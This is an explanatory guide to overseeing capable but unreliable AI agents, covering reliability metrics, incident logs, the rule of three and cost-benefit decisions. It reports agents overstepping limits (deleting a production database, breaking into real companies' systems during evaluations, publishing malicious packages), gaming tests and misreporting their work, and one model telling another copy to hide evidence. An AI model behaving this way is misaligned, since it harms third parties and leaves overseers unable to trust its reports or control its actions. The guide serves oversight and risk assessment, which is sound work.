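# How to oversee a capable AI system kept in use despite a poor record

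## What it means to keep a capable but unreliable AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or issuing refunds. Companies now give agents work with real consequences, and some agents have done it badly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data behind a service, despite instructions not to. Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without its user's confirmation.

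People do not always switch off an AI system after it fails. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey by the research firm GWI in which AI was an everyday tool for 81% of UK business leaders, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

Some organisations keep the system but restrict what it may do. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents either let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks, without human review, or were working towards this within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The 19-point fall may partly reflect differences in who responded. Plumb notes that enterprises continue to invest in tools for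 evaluating agents, so these firms were not giving up on them. The agents still need a supervisor, meaning any person answerable for what the system does, including those who review its work or respond to alerts.

### Capability, reliability and trustworthiness

People usually praise an agent for its capability (what it can do at its best or on some attempts). A supervisor depends more on its reliability (how often it does a task correctly) and its trustworthiness (whether it stays within its instructions and truthfully reports what it did).

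An AI system can be much more capable than it is reliable. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its attempts at some task, and that the attempts are independent. Over five attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once, which researchers call pass@5, but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times, which they call pass^5. A demonstration that shows the best of five attempts reflects pass@5, but pass^5 is what matters to a customer who needs the task done every working day for a week.

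Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, looked for this gap in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They gave agents built on these models 165 general-assistant tasks, such as web research and file handling, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and injected tool failures. They divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs. Robustness is whether it still performs well when a tool fails or someone rephrases the request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to when it is right. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks a constraint and how much harm follows.

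Their score for consistent outcomes shows how separate reliability is from capability. The score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A supervisor can learn to stop assigning the task to an agent that always fails, but has to check every attempt by one that succeeds half the time.

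Over 24 months of releases, the models became substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and almost not at all on the general-assistant tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and some got different results when the researchers only reworded the instruction. Newer models did state their confidence more accurately and break fewer constraints. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base, but the results still give buyers enough reason not to infer reliability from a high accuracy score.

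Reliability also doesn't guarantee that an agent is trustworthy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants.

### How task length depends on the success rate

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the evaluation organisation updates as it tests new models, describes a measure of capability that includes a success rate. For most tasks in its software, machine learning and cybersecurity suite, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's probability of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted probability is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons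 measure task difficulty in human working time, not how long the agent works. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person.

In May 2026 METR published results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model's 50% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, was at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On the same tests, then, requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% shortens the tasks the model can handle by a factor of at least five.

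The figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is best read as meaning that the model is beyond what METR's current tasks measure well. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to The Decoder, so the upper end of the curve depends largely on a handful of results. The model's 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

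In an essay that METR (2026) published in January, one of the method's main authors explains that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. Better results on very hard tasks can therefore lower the 80% horizon. The author also warns against assuming that every task shorter than the 50% horizon can be delegated. Some work, where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. An 80% rate is well below that, and if an agent fails one three-hour task in five, someone still has to find out which one. Nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon with this method, because it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones among them.

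How easily a task can be checked matters as well as its length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations in which AI systems completed very large software engineering tasks that were easy to verify. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear success criteria that software can score. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks, and much of a company's work is messier than the tasks METR used.

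### Two kinds of poor record

An agent's record is the known history of its successes, errors and breaches, and how much use that history covers. Some poor records consist of honest errors, in which the agent stayed within its instructions and truthfully described what it had done, but got the task wrong. A miscalculated refund is a typical case. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

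Other systems have poor records because they acted against instructions or reported falsely. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found both cheating and concealment. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model packaged exploits into its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. OpenAI also shared incidents with METR, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR adds that how often a model cheats can depend on the wording of prompts and tasks.

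Cheating makes an AI system's record unreliable, as well as its work. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

"Honest" here describes an AI system's conduct, so using the word doesn't require knowing what the system intends. Replit's assistant may have deleted the database because it was confused, but even then its supervisors would have learned that a written prohibition was not enough to stop it.

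Checking the work helps a lot when an agent's errors are honest. The agent is not trying to hide them, so tests and human review that catch most of them this month will probably catch a similar share next month, provided the work stays similar. The agent's notes can also help a reviewer find the weak spots. A supervisor cannot rely on any of this if the agent exploits tests or misreports its actions. Its summary is no longer good evidence, and a passed test may show only that the agent exploited the test. The supervisor then needs limits on access that hold whatever the agent attempts, and a log of its actions that the agent cannot alter.

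Even improved behavior becomes hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the misconduct, which was fairly overt. It also said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

Severity is separate from honesty. A defect is a fault in delivered work that review could catch. A serious incident is a rare event that causes large or irreversible harm, such as deleting live data or gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and some are catastrophic. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability average. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time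 and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% could look excellent on average.

### Why organisations keep such systems

The most obvious reason to keep an unreliable AI system is the value of its work. Google Cloud's 2025 research on software development found that 90% of respondents used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had raised their productivity, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) also describes rising use and falling trust among more than 49,000 developers. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 84% in that survey used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76% a year earlier, and 46% did not trust their accuracy. People's beliefs about their own productivity are weak evidence of the real gain, but they may be enough to keep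 a tool in use.

A substitute may also be hard to find. Returning the work to people requires staff who have time and still know how to do it, and they become scarcer as dependence on the agent grows. Changing supplier may help little, since Rabanser and colleagues found that the leading providers' models were similarly reliable. Competition also discourages withdrawal, because a firm that gives up its agent while most of its rivals' programmers use AI tools has reason to fear falling behind, even if those tools deliver less than their users believe.

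People also expect the next version to be better, and on capability they have good reason to. When the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey in April 2026, the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview came close to that before the survey closed. The median expert also gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon at the same success rate by 2030.

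A better model may not need less supervision. The Princeton results show reliability lagging behind accuracy, and METR's January essay argues that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if the newer system needs half as many interventions, it will probably fail in more complex ways, and each intervention will take more human labour. It is reasonable to expect the next version to fix some faults, but that is a poor reason to postpone safeguards. Whether any of these reasons justifies keeping a particular system is a separate decision.

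### How an agent differs from an unreliable employee

A capable but unreliable AI agent is harder to oversee than a talented employee who makes mistakes, because it can carry out a damaging series of actions before anyone has read the first. A company can also run many copies of the agent at once, which increases the volume of work while the reviewers' hours stay the same.

The copies also share faults, so ten copies of an agent can all make the same mistake, whereas ten careless employees would mostly make different ones. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Assigning another copy to the tasks it always failed would probably not have helped.

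An agent also cannot be sued or struck off a professional register, so people and organisations bear the consequences of its mistakes. UK business leaders disagree about who is responsible when an AI-informed decision goes wrong. In a GWI survey reported by ITPro, 34% said responsibility is shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output.

### The supervisor's tasks

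A hypothetical software company has a coding agent that proposes 1,000 changes to its programs each week, of which 20 are seriously defective. Human reviewers catch 70% of the defective changes, so 6 get through. A real company wouldn't know exactly how many changes were defective, because some defects stay hidden for months.

The company wants the other 980 changes and would like to keep the agent. Its supervisors then have these tasks, roughly in this order:

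1. Read the record, and work out how much it can tell them about future use.
2. Decide whether to keep the agent, restrict it or withdraw it.
3. Limit what it can reach and change, for instance by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems.
4. Check its work before anyone uses it.
5. Monitor what it does. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags suspect behaviour, and its coverage is the share of the agent's activity that it examines. It needs to follow the trajectory, the whole sequence of steps in a task, because an agent can do harm on the way to a correct result.
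6. Keep the human supervisors attentive and competent, including those who review hundreds of sound changes for every bad one.
7. Contain the company's dependence on the agent by maintaining a fallback: the people, tools or other system that would do the work if the company switched the agent off.
8. Pause the agent after a failure, and settle what has to be true before it goes back to work.

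## Working out what the system's record shows

Ten incidents in 500 uses is a much higher rate than ten in 500,000, but either record could look clean if nobody had searched for incidents. To work out how often its coding agent goes wrong, the hypothetical software company should log every incident with its severity and count the uses in which that kind of incident could have happened. It should also keep a separate record for each version of the agent and note how each incident was discovered.

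### What goes in the incident log

Severity should reflect the harm done. A separate field should record whether the agent broke an instruction or misreported its actions, because a clear breach can do no harm and would then be missing from a log of actual damage. For example, in July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and it never reached the police, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

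A severity grade also needs a description beside it. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), places several incidents from that summer at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (fundamental compromise of control). They range from a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project, which a human maintainer rejected. In all of them, IST found that some safety classifiers (software that blocks prohibited activity) were off, there was no real-time monitoring, and some route to the internet was open. Conditions like these are more useful to a supervisor than the grade because a supervisor can change them, so they belong in the log.

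How incidents were discovered helps show how many are missing from the company's log. If the company's own tests caught nine of the last ten, the log is probably fairly complete. If customers reported nine of the ten, the company's checks are poor, and there are probably other incidents that customers could not have noticed.

An early warning can also fail to reach anyone who would act on it. In a letter to Anthropic, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged that one of its internal teams saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that nobody escalated the significance of this (Casar, 2026). It is worth logging the date each incident happened, the date anyone first noticed it, and the date a supervisor learned of it.

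### The rule of three

Suppose the company's agent has now made 3,000 changes, three weeks' work, without a serious incident. Let *p* be the probability that any one change causes a serious incident, and treat the changes as independent. The chance of *n* clean changes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* makes a long clean run unlikely, so the supervisors can look for the value of *p* at which a run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

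(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the incident rate after *n* uses with no incident, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

The bound for 3,000 changes is 1 in 1,000. The agent makes 1,000 changes a week, so three weeks without a serious incident are still compatible with an average of one a week. The true rate may be far lower, but three weeks is too short to show it.

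Ruling out more than one serious incident a year takes much longer. The agent makes 52,000 changes a year, so the company would need about 156,000 clean changes, or three years of use. Few companies will run the same version of an agent for that long. A clean record alone can't show that an agent won't cause a rare disaster.

Ordinary defects are much easier to measure. About 60 of the 3,000 changes are seriously defective and reviewers catch about 42, which is enough for a rough estimate of the defect rate. That estimate is still too low, because the other 18 enter the log only if somebody finds them later. Undetected incidents also affect the rule of three. If the company would notice only half of all serious incidents, the bound doubles, and three apparently clean weeks are compatible with two serious incidents a week.

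The count of uses should include only those in which the incident could have happened. Suppose only 300 of the 3,000 changes touched the live database. The bound on deletions of live data is then 1 in 100 of those changes. At the current pace of 100 such changes a week, the bound is still one deletion a week. But if the company lets the agent make 500 a week, the same clean record is compatible with up to five. A supervisor who had divided by all 3,000 changes would have missed this increase.

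With one incident in *n* uses, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 1 in 630 for the company's 3,000 changes.

### Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure

Even a company with a very large record can know little about what it contains. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity evaluations.

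Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found that in six of them Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected.

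The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three in a day. Neither of the two organisations it reached had detected anything, so waiting for complaints would not have worked.

The first search was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine independently, Anthropic came across a set that its search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic published an alignment assessment of the incidents, an analysis of why the models behaved as they did, on 9 September. Its log at that point would have looked like this:

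| Model | Runs | What it did | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | July |
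| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real | July |

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also already knew what the four looked like when it designed the search.

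Dividing six runs by 141,006 gives a rate of about 1 in 23,500, which would be close to useless to a supervisor. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise and hit the same company, so they were not independent. The danger was also concentrated in exercises that had gone wrong. In at least two of the three July incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its intended target before it attacked a real one. When Anthropic later simulated an exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic warns that this rate is probably inflated, because the simulation is designed to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, much of the difference between the two rates comes from which runs are counted as opportunities for harm.

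### Casar's criticism

Casar had first questioned Anthropic on 10 August, asking among other things whether the company had learned of the incidents only through the review that followed OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic replied on 24 August, and on 2 September Casar called the reply insufficient. He said Anthropic had not fully answered which models, evaluation types and period the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He added that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them.

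The question about coverage matters because outsiders who don't know how many runs belonged to each model cannot work out a rate for any of them. On detection, Anthropic's own account largely supports Casar. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's security work had overlooked third-party evaluations. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

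Anthropic's reply had also said that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. The September assessment, published a week after his second letter, met some of his demands. It disclosed the fourth incident, described the follow-up experiments and released the Mythos 5 transcript.

### Keeping the explanation apart from the event

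Anthropic changed both its count of the incidents and its explanation for them. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in how the model was inclined to act. Claude's written reasoning had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed.

In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

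The best evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence in front of it as real in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, and edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside the sandbox stayed at around 45%. The model abandoned its original way of uploading the package in every replay only when the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public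 internet.

These methods have weaknesses, since the model's answers changed with the wording of the question and AI graders classified much of the output. Still, which of the two explanations is right matters in practice. If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about where it was, clearer information might have fixed the problem. But in the replays, clearer information mostly changed what the model wrote and not what it did.

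A company should log the agent's actions as facts and mark any explanation of them as provisional, with a date and the evidence for it. The agent's own account of its motives is one piece of that evidence.

The list of incidents can change too. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases from a wider review. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a token or fee to reach restricted data, and used link-shortening services to get past its web tool's limits. The review is continuing, and Anthropic expects to report more cases, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

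Public incident databases can lag behind such revisions. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry from 1 September, dates the incidents to between April and July because Anthropic had not yet disclosed the one from January.

### A separate record for each version

Pooling the incidents in the table into one record for "Claude" would be a mistake, because different versions behaved differently. In the simulated exercise where Mythos 5 acted harmfully in 82% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. But newer versions were not always better, as the rate was 22% for Opus 4.7 and 39% for the later Opus 4.8.

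In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was evaluating Mythos 5 when the model tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic later replayed the episode from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%.

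A product can have more than one candidate version, and a difference between versions that is too small for tests to distinguish from noise may still matter a good deal in use. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries, such as an impossible task where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other had not, and it scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

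When the supplier replaces the model behind the company's coding agent, the count in the rule of three should go back to zero. The old version's 3,000 clean changes are a reason to be hopeful about the new one, but they are not part of its record. New instructions, tools or permissions can have the same effect as a new model. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40% when placed three steps earlier.

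### How scoring changes the record

Two people can also read the same log and disagree about how good the agent is. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the model's time horizon was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares these figures with those of other models. With a horizon of 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, it would be far ahead of both.

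Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, does 60 properly, fails 25 and cheats on 15. Its success rate is 60% if the supervisor counts cheating as failure, 71% if the supervisor discards the cheating attempts, and 75% if the supervisor counts them as successes. The differences are modest because the cheating is spread evenly over the record. METR had a harder problem because discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour figure runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. When METR counts cheating as failure, which is its usual method, the interval is 5 to 40 hours.

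METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, so counting it as failure is the right choice for a supervisor who wants to know how often the agent does the work as asked. Counting it as success gives some idea of what the agent might achieve when it ignores the rules, which matters for deciding what the agent should have access to. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating is the hardest option to defend, because the agent may well cheat most on the tasks it finds most difficult, and dropping those makes the rest of its record look better than it is.

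The company can avoid most of this trouble by logging each task the system cheated on twice, as a failure to do the work and as a breach of instructions. It should also keep the raw counts so that someone else can score them differently.

METR concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, although its own 270-hour figure might suggest otherwise. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

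### Where the statistics fail

The rule of three assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that its models could behave as badly as they did in these incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The models met those conditions only by accident. Anthropic has since added such a test and expects that other gaps remain.

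A system's record on one kind of task may also be a poor guide to its behavior on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 27% of runs of the simulated cybersecurity exercise, a fairly low rate compared with Mythos 5's. But when it had to cross its sandbox boundary to finish simulated coding and data work, it tried to do so in 70% of runs, the highest rate of the eight models. If the company moves its agent from internal tools to customer billing, it should treat most of the existing record as background.

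The statistics also don't account for incidents that nobody has found. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had broken into outside systems in January, but nobody knew until August. The break-in happened during a test without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but METR assessed the model without knowing a highly relevant part of its history.

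The record sometimes omits a whole category of use. Anthropic's first risk report, in February, left out the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and the discovery has led it to think other unknown problems of this kind are more likely.

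Some systems also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results in testing may not carry over to ordinary use.

METR's statement about its own evaluations is a good model for reporting a clean result. In August METR (2026) wrote that it had done an initial scan, that it currently had "no evidence" of agents hacking third parties, and that a more detailed update would follow. The coding agent's supervisors could similarly report that they have searched the deployment logs and customer complaints and so far found no serious incident in this version's 3,000 changes, all of which were to internal tools.

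## Deciding whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the system

After reading an agent's record, a supervisor can leave the agent alone, restrict its use, or switch it off. The hypothetical software company could limit its coding agent to some tasks or some staff, keep it away from customers, or have a person approve everything it produces.

### What speaks for each option

Full use, with nobody reading the output first, makes sense when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. It suits the coding agent poorly, because all 20 of its weekly defects would reach the product unless automated tests caught them.

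Restricting the agent to certain tasks or staff works well when a small share of its uses accounts for most of the danger. For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that only a group of testers would at first have the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with wider access for defensive work to follow. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to know in advance which uses are dangerous.

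If a company uses the agent only internally, the people using it know its faults, and more of any harm falls on the company that chose to run it. But companies sometimes protect internal systems less carefully than their products. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that these classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats with the models for eleven months, until April 2026.

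Keeping the agent in use under review, as the company does now, suits work that a person can check much faster than they could do it. Review does not protect against harm the agent does while working, such as deleting a database before there is any change to review.

Withdrawal is the right choice when even a small chance of failure outweighs the value of the work, or when the agent has shown that it gets around restrictions. It is also the only option that doesn't require the company to understand how the agent fails.

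### What the coding agent is worth each week

Suppose that each of the 1,000 weekly changes saves the company $50 compared with having a programmer write it, after paying for review. That is $50,000 a week. The six defects that get past the reviewers cost $1,000 each, which leaves $44,000. A serious incident, such as the loss of customers' data, would cost $2 million. If *q* is the chance of such an incident in any one week, the agent's average weekly value is:

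$44,000 − (*q* × $2,000,000)

At a 1% weekly chance the agent is worth $24,000 a week. At 5% it loses $56,000 a week. It breaks even at 2.2%.

The record is unlikely to show which of these is most accurate. If the agent runs for 60 weeks without a serious incident, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the incident rate of 3/60, or about 5% a week. An agent with a 3% weekly risk would lose $16,000 a week on average and would still have about a one in six chance of a clean 60 weeks. Lowering the upper bound to 2.2% would take about 136 clean weeks, or more than two and a half years, with the same version of the agent.

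Outcomes also vary widely around the average. Even at a 1% weekly risk, the company has a 41% chance of at least one serious incident within a year. A company that could not survive a $2 million loss should not be much reassured by an average gain of $24,000 a week.

Fortunately, the company can make a sensible decision without knowing the risk. About 100 of the agent's weekly changes touch the live database. Giving those back to programmers would lose $5,000 of savings and avoid about $600 of escaped defects, so the restriction costs $4,400 a week. It pays for itself if it lowers the weekly chance of a serious incident by more than 0.22 percentage points. If changes to the live database carry 80% of the risk, the figures are:

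| Option | Weekly value if the original risk is 1% | Weekly value if the original risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, under review | +$24,000 | −$56,000 |
| All tasks except changes to the live database, under review | +$35,600 | +$19,600 |
| Withdrawal | $0 | $0 |

The restriction is better than unrestricted use in both columns. The 80% is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The restriction is worthwhile as long as database changes account for more than 4.4% of the original risk if that risk is 5%, or more than 22% of it if the risk is 1%.

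The $2 million is also a guess, so the company should repeat the calculation with $500,000 and with $10 million. Because programmers delete databases too, the relevant risk is how much more often the agent does it.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, the company's safety team had found that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done.

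Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", in which a model makes less effort when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this greater persistence against the danger of unauthorised action. The two may be hard to separate in practice, since a model that persists through obstacles will sometimes meet one that somebody put there on purpose.

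GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. GPT-6 Astra had done very well on at least one test of whether a model stays in scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that on this test, designed after the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

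In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite rating it "critical" for cybersecurity risk and "high" for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was also the company's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring and tightening its filters. So the company was willing to sell a very capable model with safeguards, but not one that overstepped its instructions and misdescribed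 its work. That distinction is sensible, although neither Bloomberg nor InfoCity gives figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra had overcome its predecessor's faults.

OpenAI's decision was also easier than the one most supervisors face, because nobody outside the company depended on GPT-6.1 Astra and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Withdrawing an agent that has handled a company's billing for a year is much more disruptive.

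### Anthropic's internal use of Model 2

Anthropic makes heavy use of a model that it does not sell. Its August 2026 Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose, calls this model "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. This is not evidence that Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to sell.

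In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, but that Anthropic could also have withheld it for safety or competitive reasons.

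Staff use Model 2 to write software, generate training data for AI models and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Keeping a system internal protects customers from its mistakes, but these uses are sensitive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version of its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, discusses the danger of a misaligned AI system sabotaging the organisation that relies on it. In the near term, Anthropic expects this danger to come mostly from systems used extensively inside major AI companies, because they might influence how their successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety.

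Restricting a system to internal use is not always less risky than releasing it, because the risk depends on what the system can access. A coding agent that only a company's staff use but that can edit the billing system may be more dangerous than one that answers customers' questions without being able to edit anything.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra similarly leaves open how high the bar should be for internal use. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports Jain's remark that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A lower bar for internal use would be reasonable for an agent that can't do much damage there, but hard to justify for one that helps to build the next model.

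### The arguments for keeping a flawed system in use

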